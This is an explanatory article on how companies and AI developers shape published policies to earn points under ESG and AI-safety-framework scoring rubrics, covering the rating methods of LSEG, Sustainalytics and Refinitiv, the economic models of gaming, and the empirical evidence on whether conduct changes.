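# How rated organizations write policies to satisfy published scoring rubrics

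## How a policy document earns points under a published rubric

Outside bodies grade companies and some other organizations on how they treat the environment, their workers, their customers' data or public safety. The graders can rarely watch an organization at work, so they read what it has published, such as annual reports, codes of conduct, privacy policies and web pages. They compare the text with a list of criteria, award points and add them up. The list, together with the rules for what counts as evidence and how the points combine, is a *scoring rubric*. Each scored item is an *indicator*, and its *weight* is the number that sets how much it counts toward the total. A *rated organization* is any organization graded this way, whether or not it asked to be.

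Graders usually publish their rubrics, so a rated organization can read the criteria before it writes its policy. A higher score may then reflect better conduct, wording that fits the rubric more closely, or both. Researchers have studied this problem mostly in ratings of large companies, but it now also arises for developers of advanced AI, because outsiders have begun to score their published safety policies.

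### Who scores, and who reads the scores

The largest group of graders rates companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters. ERM's *Rate the Raters 2025* (2025), which draws on a survey of 386 corporate sustainability professionals, distinguishes active raters, which require companies to send them data, from passive raters, which collect public information and invite companies to review it. The London Stock Exchange Group scores more than 16,000 listed companies using only public documents, according to its methodology (LSEG, 2026). Nonprofit graders cover fewer companies and narrower subjects. The Corporate Human Rights Benchmark scores large companies on respect for human rights, and Ranking Digital Rights scores technology and telecommunications companies on privacy and free expression. Since 2024, groups such as SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute have graded AI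 developers.

Investors are the main audience for ESG scores. In ERM's survey, 46 percent of companies ranked investor demand as their top reason for engaging with raters, and 23 percent ranked customers first, up from 7 percent two years earlier. Some respondents also mentioned banks, or executive pay that depends partly on the ratings. The scores seem to affect share prices. *Do Firms Care About ESG Ratings?* (Kiesel and Schnitzler, 2024) cites research on downgrades that came purely from a change of method at the rater Sustainalytics. The affected shares lost about 1 percent within a month, relative to their expected performance.

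Raters publish their criteria partly for legal reasons. An EU regulation on ESG ratings, Regulation 2024/3005, requires raters to disclose how they work, and LSEG publishes a table that matches its methodology to the regulation item by item. Raters have also faced years of complaints that nobody could tell what their numbers meant. And many graders want companies to respond to the criteria, so they have to tell companies what they are looking for. LSEG, for example, lists "transparency stimulation" among its principles, by which it means that a company should lose points for staying silent on something that matters in its industry.

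### One yes/no question, from text to score

One indicator in LSEG's older scoring model, which it inherited from the data company Refinitiv and still publishes, is the question "Does the company have a water efficiency policy?" Software suggests passages from the company's public documents, and a human reviewer makes the final choice under written rules that leave no room for discretion. The company gets a 1 if the reviewer finds a policy, and a 0 if it has no policy or publishes only partial information or nothing on the subject. Because LSEG uses no estimates or private information, a company that saves water diligently still gets a 0 if it has never written a policy, and a published policy earns a 1 even if nobody follows it.

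Silence used to cost less. Until 2020, as Kiesel and Schnitzler explain, Refinitiv gave missing data half of the maximum score.

The 1 or 0 is only the start, because the model then ranks each company against others in its industry:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{companies with a worse value} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{companies with the same value, itself included})}{\text{companies with a value}}$$

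LSEG works through the calculation for a sister question, whether a company has an emissions policy, using twelve water utilities. Five have a policy and seven do not. Each of the five beats seven companies and ties with five, so it scores (7 + 2.5) / 12, or 0.79. The other seven score 0. (The formula on its own would give them 0.29, but the table in the methodology sets them to 0.)

If a sixth utility publishes an emissions policy, its score rises from 0 to 0.75, and the original five each fall from 0.79 to 0.75. If all twelve publish one, they all score 0.5. In general, when *k* out of *N* companies have the policy, each of them scores 1 − *k*/2*N*. The first company to write a policy gains the most, but even the last gains half a point, so a company without a policy always has a reason to write one.

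The same worked example also scores actual carbon emissions, adjusted for company size, which eleven of the utilities reported. The utility with the lowest emissions scored 0.95, and the one with the third lowest scored 0.77, slightly less than a utility earned for having an emissions policy.

The model then sums a company's indicator scores within each of ten categories, ranks the companies again on those sums, and multiplies each category score by a weight that depends on the industry. Water falls under "resource use", which has a weight of 0.15 for water utilities in LSEG's example and about 0.02 for banks. A water policy therefore affects a utility's score much more than a bank's, which seems right.

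The weights are odder for several categories based on yes/no questions, including human rights. Their weight in an industry rises with the share of its companies that disclose the item, so companies influence the weights through what they choose to publish.

The one check from outside the company's own documents is LSEG's combined score, which also takes account of scandals in the news. In LSEG's example, a utility with an ESG score of 0.64 and a poor controversies score of 0.25 gets a combined score of 0.44, the average of the two. A company with no scandals in the news keeps its original score.

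### Policy, disclosure and performance indicators

An emissions policy and an emissions figure are different kinds of evidence. Sustainalytics, owned by the investment research firm Morningstar, intended each of its criteria to measure preparedness, disclosure or performance. In *ESG Ratings Management*, Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2024) sorted all 163 criteria that Sustainalytics used between 2009 and 2019 into these three categories. Three of the environmental criteria show the difference between a policy and a figure.

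"Formal Environmental Policy" is a *policy indicator*, a type Sustainalytics calls "preparedness". A company satisfies it by having a written policy or commitment. "Participation in Carbon Disclosure Project" is a *disclosure indicator*. The Carbon Disclosure Project, now called CDP, is a nonprofit that collects environmental data from companies through a questionnaire. A company earns these points by taking part, regardless of its answers. "Carbon Intensity" is a *performance indicator*, which is based on a measured result, in this case the company's emissions relative to its size.

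Under that method, every indicator had a raw score from 0 to 100 and a percentage weight, and the rating was the weighted sum. Cornaggia and Cornaggia found only 17 different raw scores in the data, with 0 and 100 the most common, because so many of the criteria were effectively yes/no questions. If a policy indicator has a weight of 2 percent, a company that had no policy and writes one that earns full marks adds two points to its total. Earning the same two points for carbon intensity could require new equipment. Cornaggia and Cornaggia also note that a company can draft a policy on money laundering at short notice, while a reporting system takes longer to build and a figure such as employee turnover is hard to change quickly.

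LSEG's newer model, introduced in March 2026, mixes the three kinds within a single topic. It keeps the water efficiency question but no longer ranks companies against their peers on it. The question is now one of twelve indicators under "Water Use", each worth one point, and the total determines a score from 0 to 5. Other points go to companies that describe a water management plan or set a target. Several go to companies that publish a figure, such as total water withdrawn or discharged. LSEG (2026) awards these points for any value, so a company that reports withdrawing ten million cubic metres does as well as one that reports ten thousand. Only one of the twelve points depends on how much water a company uses, and it goes to companies whose freshwater withdrawal relative to revenue is in the lowest quarter among their peers.

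So a company could meet eleven of the twelve indicators with policies, targets and published figures while using as much water as before. To guard against greenwashing, LSEG has capped the water score at 3 for companies without a quantified target for reducing their water use. Such a target requires more than a general policy, but it is still a written commitment. The company earns the point when it sets the target, before anyone knows whether it will meet it.

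Policy indicators still have some value. A company that intends to cut its water use will probably write the intention down at some point, and outsiders cannot yet measure next year's use. Clarity AI, another rater, likewise scores policies and current performance separately, and uses news of controversies to check both. But a policy indicator does not distinguish a sincere company from one that is merely well advised. Graders can make the requirement more demanding, for instance by joining several conditions with "and", as some human rights benchmarks do, but the evidence is still a text that the rated organization wrote.

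### The company sees its marks

Many raters show companies their findings and invite comments, sometimes before publishing. Sustainalytics sends a draft report to every company it researches and asks for feedback and updated information. Cornaggia and Cornaggia found this step in its descriptions of its method from both 2017 and 2021. Simon MacMahon, its head of ESG research, has said that new information does not always change a rating but that the analysts do listen, and that some company staff "forcefully argue for their point of view". LSEG notifies newly rated companies at least two working days before it first publishes their ratings, and lets companies review the underlying data and sources. ISS offers a tool that lets companies check and comment on the data behind their scores, according to its *E&S Disclosure QualityScore Methodology and Research Process* (2026). Companies reach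 the tool through ISS Corporate Solutions, which also sells them advice on ESG.

This step makes sense because analysts miss things, and a company can lose investors or customers over a wrong score. One participant at a discussion ERM held in 2025 complained that data collection had become less accurate since some raters began using AI for it.

Whoever drafts the company's policies can also use the assessment as a list of the indicators on which the company scored nothing. If the answer to the water efficiency question is "no", the company can point the analyst to a passage in its annual report that the analyst overlooked, or publish one if none exists. At least with LSEG, explaining privately how the company's plants save water won't raise the score, because only public text counts and no employee may adjust a score by hand. Once the text is public, the score may change soon, since LSEG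 refreshes its data and recalculates its scores every week.

Some companies are open about working this way. "Gap analyses become the layout for what disclosures are missing", a sustainability manager at an energy company told ERM, adding that the company then decides what it can achieve in the coming year. This can be a sensible way to run a sustainability department. A company that learns from a rater that it has no water policy may write one and intend to follow it. The rater changes a 0 to a 1 when it sees the new policy, but can't tell from that indicator alone whether the company intends to follow it.

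### Safety frameworks

An AI developer's *safety framework* is its published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models, such as help with making biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, or the loss of human control over a model. In a typical framework, the developer names the dangerous capabilities it will test for, sets thresholds at which they require stronger protection, describes the safeguards for each threshold, and assigns responsibility for deciding whether to continue development or release a model. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within nine months. Many of the others resulted from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Nonprofit groups soon drew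 up rubrics for these documents, with criteria such as how clearly a developer defines its thresholds. These groups have less to check the text against than ESG raters do, because catastrophic risk has no agreed unit of measurement like a tonne of carbon.

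## Writing for the score versus changing the practice

When a water utility's rating rises after it publishes a water efficiency policy, the utility may have started to save water. It may have been saving water for years and only now put the practice in writing. Or it may have published the policy and still not be saving water.

### What counts as a cosmetic gain

A *cosmetic gain* is a rise in score with no change in the conduct that the score is meant to measure. Ball (2019), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, describes consumers who spread their spending across several credit cards, which lowers their credit utilization rate and improves their credit score but makes them no less likely to default.

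Whether a higher score reflects a real change depends on what the score is for. LSEG wants to encourage transparency, and a company that publishes its water withdrawals for the first time has become more transparent. But the total score is misleading when an investor treats it as a measure of how much water the company saves.

Taken literally, the definition also covers the utility that saved water for years before writing a policy. That case is better treated separately, as *belated disclosure*, because the old score was too low and the new one is more accurate. Suppose a company's published score rises from 40 to 70 after it rewrites its policies, but a rater who could watch everything it does would give it 60. The first 20 points of the increase correct an error, and the last 10 are cosmetic. In practice nobody knows the true score, so researchers have to look for changes in conduct that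 should accompany a better score, such as lower emissions or fewer accidents.

*Selective disclosure* can mislead without any false statements. Marquis and Toffel's *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* uses the term for the practice of revealing mostly less harmful figures, which obscures a company's worse overall record. The paper treats greenwashing as one type, in which a company reveals its good environmental actions and conceals the bad ones. It measures selective disclosure as the share of relevant environmental indicators that a company publishes minus the share of its total environmental damage that those indicators cover.

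In one example, a railroad emits 27 pollutants and publishes figures for 22 of them, or 81 percent. If those 22 cause only 51 percent of the damage, the railroad scores 0.30 for selective disclosure. A cement maker that publishes only its greenhouse gas emissions would probably score below zero, because it discloses little but includes the emissions that do the most damage. A rubric that awards one point per published figure would still rank the railroad far above the cement maker.

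Selective disclosure can produce a cosmetic gain, but companies also do it when no one is scoring them. A company can also make a cosmetic gain without hiding anything, by writing a policy on a new subject. Using data on 4,750 companies in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007, Marquis and Toffel found that more environmentally damaging companies disclosed less selectively, especially in countries where they faced more scrutiny. They attribute this to such companies attracting more attention and having more to fear from getting caught.

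### Policies that nobody follows, and policies that do not work

Sociologists call a lasting gap between an organization's formal policy and its daily practice *decoupling*. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) introduced the idea to explain why organizations keep creating offices, programs and rules that seem to have little effect on the work. According to the paper, organizations need outsiders' trust and earn it by having the structures outsiders consider proper, such as a personnel department or a safety program. But general rules are a poor fit for the particular problems that come up in the work, so an organization that enforced all its rules and carefully checked the results would mostly produce a public record of its failures.

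The organization therefore keeps its rules separate from its work. Managers set vague goals, leave the details to professionals and avoid collecting data on results. In Meyer and Rowan's example, hospitals treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore their cure rates. Outsiders often cooperate by not inspecting too closely.

Decoupling may last for decades, with or without a rater, while a cosmetic gain occurs when a score rises. A decoupled policy can cause a cosmetic gain if a grader gives points for it. Large American corporations in the late 1980s and early 1990s provide an unusually clear example of such a policy. Westphal and Zajac's *Explaining Institutional Decoupling* describes how these companies faced pressure to show that they had their managers under control, and how many adopted programs to buy back their own shares. Some then bought the shares, while others largely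 did not carry out their programs.

A gap between policy and practice can arise without anyone intending it, so a cosmetic gain in score does not require bad faith. *Faking it or muddling through* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) draws on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinationals. Where local units responded to outside pressure without coordination across the company, the response was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unplanned.

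A company can also carry out its policy fully without achieving what the policy was meant to achieve. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call this a gap between means and ends, and argue that it has become more common and more consequential than the gap between policy and practice. For example, a utility might hold every water-saving workshop it promised and still use as much water as before. Bromley and Powell expect organizations in this position to become more complicated, keep reforming themselves and divert resources from their main goals.

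Wijen (2014) argues in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* that this kind of decoupling is most common where outsiders struggle to understand practices, causes and performance. AI safety looks like such a field. A developer can run every test in its safety framework on schedule without anyone knowing how much the tests reduce the chance of a catastrophe. That developer has earned its points if the score is meant to show whether it follows its procedures, but nobody can yet tell whether it has earned them if the score is meant to show whether its models are safe.

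Sauder and Espeland's *The discipline of rankings* found that American law schools could not shield themselves from published rankings. The rankings changed how people saw legal education, partly through coercion and partly through their allure. One likely reason the schools could not shield themselves is that law school rankings rely heavily on figures such as admission test scores and graduates' employment, which a school can't improve by publishing a policy. But a change in practice is not always the one the public wanted. A school that moves scholarship money toward applicants with high test scores changes what it does without necessarily teaching law any better.

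### Four cases

If a utility has recycled water since 2015 and now publishes a policy describing the recycling, the policy is belated disclosure, as long as it doesn't overstate what the utility does. The policy may also have some value of its own, because a later manager who wants to stop recycling will have to contradict a public document.

It is harder to judge whether points are cosmetic when a company adopts a policy now and carries it out two years later. The points are cosmetic until the practice catches up, so a researcher who checks after one year will report a gap, while one who checks after three will report a success. Both are right, but only the later check can show whether the gap lasted, as decoupling requires. The reason the practice changed also matters. The written policy contributed to the change if employees used it to argue for a budget, but not if a drought forced the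 company to save water anyway.

Companies also copy clauses from each other. A company may follow a clause it copied, so copying doesn't prove that the gain is cosmetic, and a clause that worked elsewhere may well be better than one its own lawyers would write. But a grader learns very little from a copied clause. Meyer and Rowan predicted that organizations in the same industry would come to look alike on paper while their practices stayed different. Once every company has the same sentence, a grader needs details that apply to only one of them, such as who is responsible for the policy and what happened the last time it came up. Even then, copying may still raise a company's score, as it did for the last company to adopt a policy under LSEG's older ranking model.

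Suppose an AI developer's policy promises not to release any model above a certain danger threshold without specified safeguards, but a later paragraph lets senior managers release one anyway if they consider it appropriate. The promise is *rubric-shaped wording*, text drafted to match a criterion and earn its points. The exception is *discretionary language*, which leaves the decision to the policy's author. If the grader gives points for the promise and overlooks the exception, the developer's score rises without the developer having to change its practice.

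This developer can release a dangerous model under the exception without breaking its policy, so an auditor who looks for a gap between the policy and the practice will find none. The policy lacks *bindingness*, the degree to which a text limits what its author may later do and lets others tell whether the author kept to it. Checking compliance with a policy like this one is therefore no substitute for reading the whole document.

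### Why text is the cheaper way to gain points

A simple model shows how a company might divide its effort between writing and doing. Let *T* be the improvement it makes to its text and *P* the improvement it makes to its practice, both starting from zero. The rubric gives text a weight of *w*ₜ and practice a weight of *w*ₚ, and each point of score is worth *b* to the company. The numbers *c*ₜ and *c*ₚ set how costly the two kinds of improvement are. Costs grow with the square of the effort, so every further improvement is more expensive than the last. The company maximizes

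$$b(w_tT + w_pP) - \tfrac{1}{2}c_tT^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}c_pP^2$$

It improves its text until a little more would cost as much as it earns, which happens when *c*ₜ*T* equals *bw*ₜ. The same reasoning applies to practice, and therefore

$$T = \frac{b\,w_t}{c_t}, \qquad P = \frac{b\,w_p}{c_p}$$

With the illustrative values *b* = 1, *w*ₜ = 0.6, *w*ₚ = 0.4, *c*ₜ = 0.5 and *c*ₚ = 4, the company chooses *T* = 1.2 and *P* = 0.1. Text adds 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72 to its score and practice adds 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, so text supplies about 95 percent of the gain, although it carries only 60 percent of the rubric's weight. The table changes one assumption at a time.

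| Assumption | Text (*T*) | Practice (*P*) | Text's share of the score gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 1.20 | 0.10 | 95% |
| Each point is worth twice as much | 2.40 | 0.20 | 95% |
| Weights swapped (text 0.4, practice 0.6) | 0.80 | 0.15 | 78% |
| Text costs four times as much | 0.30 | 0.10 | 82% |

Higher stakes double both the cosmetic gain and the gain from practice, so each one's share of the total stays the same. Someone who cares only about conduct might accept higher stakes because practice improves, even if the scores greatly exaggerate the improvement. Making text more expensive to write removes most of the cosmetic gain but doesn't improve practice. Shifting the rubric's weight toward practice improves practice, but with these costs that weight would have to reach about 0.74 for practice to account for half the score gain.

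Among its many simplifications, the model assumes that the grader awards points for a policy's text regardless of what the company does, and that writing a policy makes the practice neither easier nor harder.

### When writing and doing compete for the same people

Often the same few people understand a subject well enough to write the policy and to carry it out, so time they spend on one is lost to the other. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) is the standard treatment of this problem in economics. One of its examples is a plan to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the test could not measure.

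In some conditions, Holmstrom and Milgrom show, it is best to offer no reward at all for the thing that can be measured. They prove this for a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not how careful or helpful the builder is, and a job done with no care is worthless. If the contract includes a bonus for speed, the builder puts all available attention into speed, because care earns nothing. With a flat fee, the builder gains nothing by neglecting care and is willing to divide the time as the homeowner prefers. (This assumes that the builder doesn't mind working up to a point.)

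The effort model can show the same danger if the cost includes an extra term, *kTP*. When *k* is positive, good practice takes more effort as the company writes more. Suppose also that the company values good practice for its own sake and would choose *P* = 0.10 if nobody scored it. With the starting numbers and no competition between the tasks (*k* = 0), scoring raises practice to 0.20. With mild competition (*k* = 0.2), practice rises only to 0.14. With stronger competition (*k* = 0.5), it falls to 0.06, below the level the company would have chosen without a score.

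Writing a policy may also help practice, because drafting it can force a company to decide who is in charge, which makes the policy easier to carry out. With *k* = −0.2, scoring raises practice to about 0.27. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, likewise, rewarding basic skills becomes more attractive when teaching them makes it easier to teach higher-order thinking.

Which of these effects is stronger is an empirical question, and the answer probably depends on the size of the company. A large company can hire separate people to deal with raters. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend putting easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks in separate jobs, so that rewards for the first don't draw effort away from the second. This would protect the engineers' time, but it would also recreate the arrangement Meyer and Rowan described, in which the people who write the policy have little to do with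 the work.

### When some companies are better at gaming than others

If every company inflated its score by the same amount, readers could subtract that amount and lose no information. Information is lost when companies inflate their scores by different amounts. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models agents that each have a *natural action*, what they would do if nobody were judging them, and a *gaming ability*, how easily they can raise their visible result. As the stakes rise, the visible result reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

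A later version of the model, in Frankel and Kartik's *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, reduces this to one line. The visible result is

$$x = \eta + s\gamma$$

where η is the natural action, γ is gaming ability and *s* combines the strength of the incentive with how easy the data are to manipulate. Say company A has a natural action of 5 and a gaming ability of 1, while company B has 4 and 3. With no incentive to game (*s* = 0), A leads by 5 to 4. At *s* = 1, B leads by 7 to 6. Had both companies had a gaming ability of 2, A would still have led, by 7 to 6.

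Suppose that across many companies, gaming ability varies as much as natural action and the two are unrelated. The natural action then accounts for 1/(1 + *s*²) of the variation in scores, which is 80 percent when *s* is 0.5, 50 percent when *s* is 1 and 20 percent when *s* is 2. In the effort model, higher stakes don't change a single company's balance between text and practice, but they still make comparisons between companies less reliable, because companies that can write policy text more easily pull further ahead on text.

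Frankel and Kartik point out that showing a score to more observers can therefore leave the existing observers with worse information. ERM's survey found that customers have become a more common reason for companies to engage with ESG raters, and by this logic their interest could make the ratings less useful to investors. Frankel and Kartik advise relying on a manipulable measure less than the data seem to justify, since that weakens the incentive to game it. A single investor may find this hard while its competitors use all the information they have.

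In the model, however, scores can stay fully informative if better companies also find it easier to raise them, because then only a good company finds a high score worth the effort. A binding commitment could work this way. A developer that already intends to hold back dangerous models loses little by promising to do so in terms that others can enforce, while a developer with no such intention could lose a great deal. Either developer could make a vague promise and lose almost nothing, so a vague promise doesn't help distinguish them.

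There is also some evidence that gaming can make a score more informative. *Stakes and Signals* compares similar students in Brazil who took the same standardized test, either as a low-stakes school accountability exam or for admission to the country's top universities. The score gap between rich and poor students was wider when admission was at stake, which suggests that wealthier students prepared for the test. Yet the scores also predicted college performance better, so whatever helped students raise their scores was apparently related to doing well later. Skill at writing policies might similarly go along with skill at carrying them out, or it might only reflect a larger legal department.

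### The argument about AI developers

The worry is that public scoring of AI safety frameworks rewards wording that matches the rubric over binding commitments. The argument rests on five premises, each of which can be true to a greater or lesser degree and may hold for one indicator but not another.

1. *Graders score the text of safety frameworks by public criteria.* A grader would fall outside the argument if it kept its criteria secret, or if most of its points depended on conduct that outsiders can observe, such as whether a developer gave independent testers access to a model before release.

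2. *Developers care about the score.* If they revised their frameworks in ways that lost points as often as they gained them, that would count against this premise. So would a failure to claim points that cost nothing. Public statements about the grades are weaker evidence either way, since a developer can complain about a grade and still rewrite its policy to improve it.

3. *Text that scores well costs a developer less than a real constraint on what it does.* Unclaimed points bear on this premise too, because lawyers may resist a firm promise that could come up in court. To tell expensive wording from indifference to the score, one would compare different indicators. A developer that collects the points for vague statements but refuses those for firm ones probably cares about its score and finds firm wording expensive.

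4. *Graders cannot tell the two apart.* Researchers could test this directly by giving graders pairs of frameworks that differ only in an exception that empties the main promise. If graders consistently marked down the version with the exception, the premise would be in trouble. It would also be in trouble if developers with high scores later kept their commitments more often than developers with low scores.

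5. *Nothing later makes the text bind.* The evidence against this would be a court, regulator or customer that held a developer to a sentence it had published, or a developer that delayed a release because its own framework left it no other choice. Wording that a developer wrote only for the points could then constrain it after all.

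## What companies changed when ESG raters scored them

Scores and conduct both change for many reasons, so improvement in both in the same year proves little. The most useful evidence comes from changes to a rater's rules, which alter the reward for a policy or report for reasons that have little to do with any single company. Cornaggia and Cornaggia studied thousands of small rule changes at Sustainalytics, and Kiesel and Schnitzler studied one large change at Refinitiv, whose scores LSEG now publishes. Companies produced more policies and reports after the Refinitiv change, and policy indicators responded most at Sustainalytics. Neither study found much sign that the companies gaining points had changed their operations. However, older research on another rater, KLD, found that some companies cut their toxic emissions after a poor rating.

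### Sustainalytics changes its weights

Cornaggia and Cornaggia had monthly data on 300 companies that Sustainalytics rated continuously from August 2009 to September 2019. They left out banks, insurers and utilities, which face special regulation. Sustainalytics had 163 criteria but applied only about 63 of them to the average company in a given month. The data contain almost 1.8 million observations, each of which is one company's raw score on one criterion in one month.

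Sustainalytics often changed its weights. In the data, a criterion's weight for a company rose about 27,700 times and fell about 23,700 times. When a weight rose, it went from 1.54 to 1.98 percent on average, and the raw score rose from 46.2 to 47.2 in the same month. When a weight fell, the score kept rising slowly, as scores generally did throughout the decade.

Such averages could mislead, so Cornaggia and Cornaggia ran a regression with three sets of *fixed effects*, which are adjustments that remove unwanted differences from a comparison. The first set removes each company's usual score on each criterion, so that a company doesn't get credit for a human rights policy it has had for years. The second removes improvements a company made across the board in a given month, perhaps because it had just hired a sustainability team. The third removes improvements that companies in general made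 on the same criterion in a given month, as might happen when board diversity is in the news. With these adjustments, the regression tests whether a company's score on a criterion rose more when Sustainalytics raised that criterion's weight more for that company than for others.

Each extra percentage point of weight on a criterion was associated with a raw score about 0.9 points higher in the same month (standard error 0.43). The estimate was positive in ten of the eleven calendar years but statistically significant in only five. Environmental criteria showed the most consistent response, while the estimate for governance criteria was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Across industries, estimates near zero were the most common, but a minority of industries had much larger ones.

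An average rise of 0.9 points is small. Many raw scores are either 0 or 100, so the rise could mean that about one company in 110 went from 0 to 100 while the rest did not change. On a criterion weighted at 2.6 percent, a rise of 0.9 points adds about 0.02 points to a company's total score.

It is also unclear how long the gains lasted. The regression includes the criterion's weight in the previous and following months, with coefficients of −0.38 and −0.44. Neither is statistically significant, but together with the current month's coefficient they add up to only 0.08. Taken literally, this would mean that a permanent increase in weight had almost no permanent effect on the score. But weights barely change from one month to the next, so the regression can't separate the three effects well, and neither the sum nor any claim that the gains were permanent deserves much confidence.

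Cornaggia and Cornaggia ran the regression separately for each kind of indicator and found the largest and most statistically significant response in policy indicators, as one would expect if companies were pursuing the points that were easiest to earn.

The response also tended to be larger at companies that earned more of their revenue in Europe, where customers and investors have cared about ESG for longer, and at companies in which ESG funds held more shares. Cornaggia and Cornaggia call the second pattern "not stark". They identified ESG funds by words such as "climate" or "ethical" in their names, and these funds owned well under 1 percent of the average company.

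### Who moved the score

The scores rose in the same month as the weights, which is surprising because a company can't rebuild a plant in a month, though it can write a policy. Cornaggia and Cornaggia think this happens because companies can comment on the draft report and improve their scores before publication, so the new weight and the better score appear together.

The scores alone don't show whether a company wrote a new policy, pointed out an old one that the analyst had missed, or made a persuasive phone call. Cornaggia and Cornaggia's summary of an earlier version of *Do Corporations Care about ESG Ratings?* describes the mechanism as companies "pressuring ESG raters", which is closer to the phone call.

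Changes in scores don't show for certain that the companies did anything. When Sustainalytics changes the weight of a criterion, it may also change how it scores that criterion, and scores would then move in the same month even if the companies did nothing.

Cornaggia and Cornaggia address this possibility. They found that scores did become more volatile when weights changed, but they argue that a new way of measuring should lower scores about as often as it raises them. Instead, scores rose when weights rose and did not fall when weights fell. Volatility around weight cuts was also smaller and more symmetric. If Sustainalytics had simply become more generous on a criterion for everyone, the regression's fixed effects would have removed that change.

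The reply works against neutral re-measurement but doesn't address another kind. When a criterion becomes more important in an industry, analysts may search its companies' documents for it more thoroughly. If a company has a zero because nobody found its policy, a better search can raise the score but can't lower it. The analysts still know about the policy when the weight later falls. Under this account, we would also expect scores to rise in the same month, not to react to weight cuts, and to change most on policy indicators.

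The dates of the newly credited policies would help show whether companies wrote them for the score after the weight changed or analysts were catching up with policies that already existed. Cornaggia and Cornaggia worked from scores and weights, not the policies themselves, so the two explanations remain hard to separate. The stronger response among companies with European customers slightly favors the idea that companies acted, but those companies may also have had more documents for a diligent analyst to find.

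There is better evidence that Sustainalytics does not adjust its criteria to please the companies it rates. A rater trying to please companies would drop the criteria on which they did badly, but scores on the criteria Sustainalytics dropped were stable or rising slightly beforehand and averaged 61.5 in the final month. New criteria started at an average of only 47.6.

Bloomberg Businessweek reviewed 155 upgrades by MSCI, another large rater, and concluded that as many as half of the companies had done nothing except benefit from "methodology changes, reweightings, or similar tweaks" (quoted in Cornaggia and Cornaggia). Such upgrades fit the definition of a cosmetic gain, although the companies didn't have to write anything to get them.

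### Looking for changes outside the documents

To find out whether conduct had changed, Cornaggia and Cornaggia used two sources that don't depend on Sustainalytics. RepRisk collects news of incidents that damage companies' reputations, such as pollution or labor abuses. The US Environmental Protection Agency's Toxics Release Inventory records how many pounds of toxic chemicals companies release, recycle, treat or transfer.

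Researchers split each raw score into the part that the criterion's weight predicted and the part that it didn't. If companies had earned the weight-driven part through better conduct, a higher value should have been followed by fewer incidents over the next twelve months. It was not, even when severe, novel or widely reported incidents were counted more heavily.

There was also almost no link between weight-driven scores and toxic chemicals over periods of up to two years. The one exception came when Cornaggia and Cornaggia looked only at performance indicators. Higher weight-driven scores were then associated with tiny reductions, of 0.003 and 0.005 standard deviations, in off-site treatment and transfer of chemicals two years later.

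This result is consistent with a cosmetic gain, but the test had little chance of detecting a real one. The average company was scored on about twenty environmental criteria at a time, and it typically responded by raising its score on one of them by a point or so. Even if its practices had improved in step with the score, the effect on its total toxic releases would probably have been too small to see. Some of the criteria, such as taking part in the Carbon Disclosure Project, have nothing to do with toxic chemicals. And a company that wrote a serious policy in 2015 might well have needed more than two years to budget for the equipment.

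So the study gives good evidence that scores changed to match the raters' weights faster than operations could have, but only weak evidence that operations never changed to match them.

When Sustainalytics changed its rating method in October 2019, companies whose share prices fell as a result bought back their own shares, according to research that Cornaggia and Cornaggia cite. This response involved neither the companies' policies nor their practices.

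### Refinitiv stops rewarding silence

In April 2020 Refinitiv stopped giving half marks for missing answers to yes/no questions, with the stated aim of getting companies to disclose more. An honest "no" had also earned half marks and now also earned nothing, according to a chapter Ferrantino wrote with Hami Amiraslani, Annita Florou and Peter Pope in *Essays on ESG and Alliances* (2025). A company therefore gained no points by admitting that it had no policy. In LSEG's worked example, five of twelve water utilities had an emissions policy. The difference in score between utilities with and without a policy would have been 0.50 under the old rule. It is 0.79 under the new rule, and would be larger if fewer utilities had a policy.

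Refinitiv also changed how it combined the answers within a category. It had previously averaged a company's percentile scores, which rewarded companies for hiding bad figures. If a company beat 90 percent of its peers on one figure and 20 percent on another, publishing both gave it an average of 0.55, while publishing only the good one gave it 0.90. The new method adds the scores together, so publishing both gives 1.10 and hiding the bad one still gives 0.90. The change removed the reward for hiding bad figures, but Refinitiv also began to reward companies for publishing even very high emissions figures.

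Refinitiv also applied the new rules to past years, so companies' scores for those years changed through no action of their own. Kiesel and Schnitzler downloaded the scores in February 2020 and again in September, then compared the two scores each company had for the same year. Of the 6,149 companies they studied, 86 percent had lost points. The average change was −7.8 on the 100-point scale, and individual changes ranged from a loss of 25 points to a gain of 10.

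Companies whose scores fell under Refinitiv's new rules gained back about 2.6 points for every ten they had lost over the following years, relative to other companies. Companies whose scores rose under the new rules showed no significant change afterwards.

Much of the recovery seems to have come from reporting. Before the change, about 40 percent of the companies that lost more than ten points had a sustainability report. Two years later, over 80 percent did. Many also set up a sustainability committee, and 60 percent had one by 2022. Publishing a sustainability report was associated with a score almost 10 points higher, more than the average company had lost.

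Another detail suggests that companies recovered by doing what the particular rater could see. Companies that began answering a questionnaire from S&P Global, a competing rater, scored almost 10 points higher with S&P. Refinitiv doesn't see the answers, and giving them did not significantly help companies recover the points they had lost with Refinitiv.

Kiesel and Schnitzler do not claim that Refinitiv caused these new reports, and suggest that it may have been responding to an existing trend. The companies Refinitiv marked down most were already catching up in the data for 2019, which predate the new rules, and they did not catch up any faster in 2020. Companies with good scores mostly had sustainability reports already, so the others would have closed the gap eventually if reporting was becoming normal.

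One of their own results, however, fits the view that Refinitiv's change prompted the companies to report more. S&P Global's scores for most of the same companies show no sign of catching up in 2019 and start to improve in 2020. Something else that happened in 2020 could also explain that improvement, and the trend in Refinitiv's own data is hard to dismiss.

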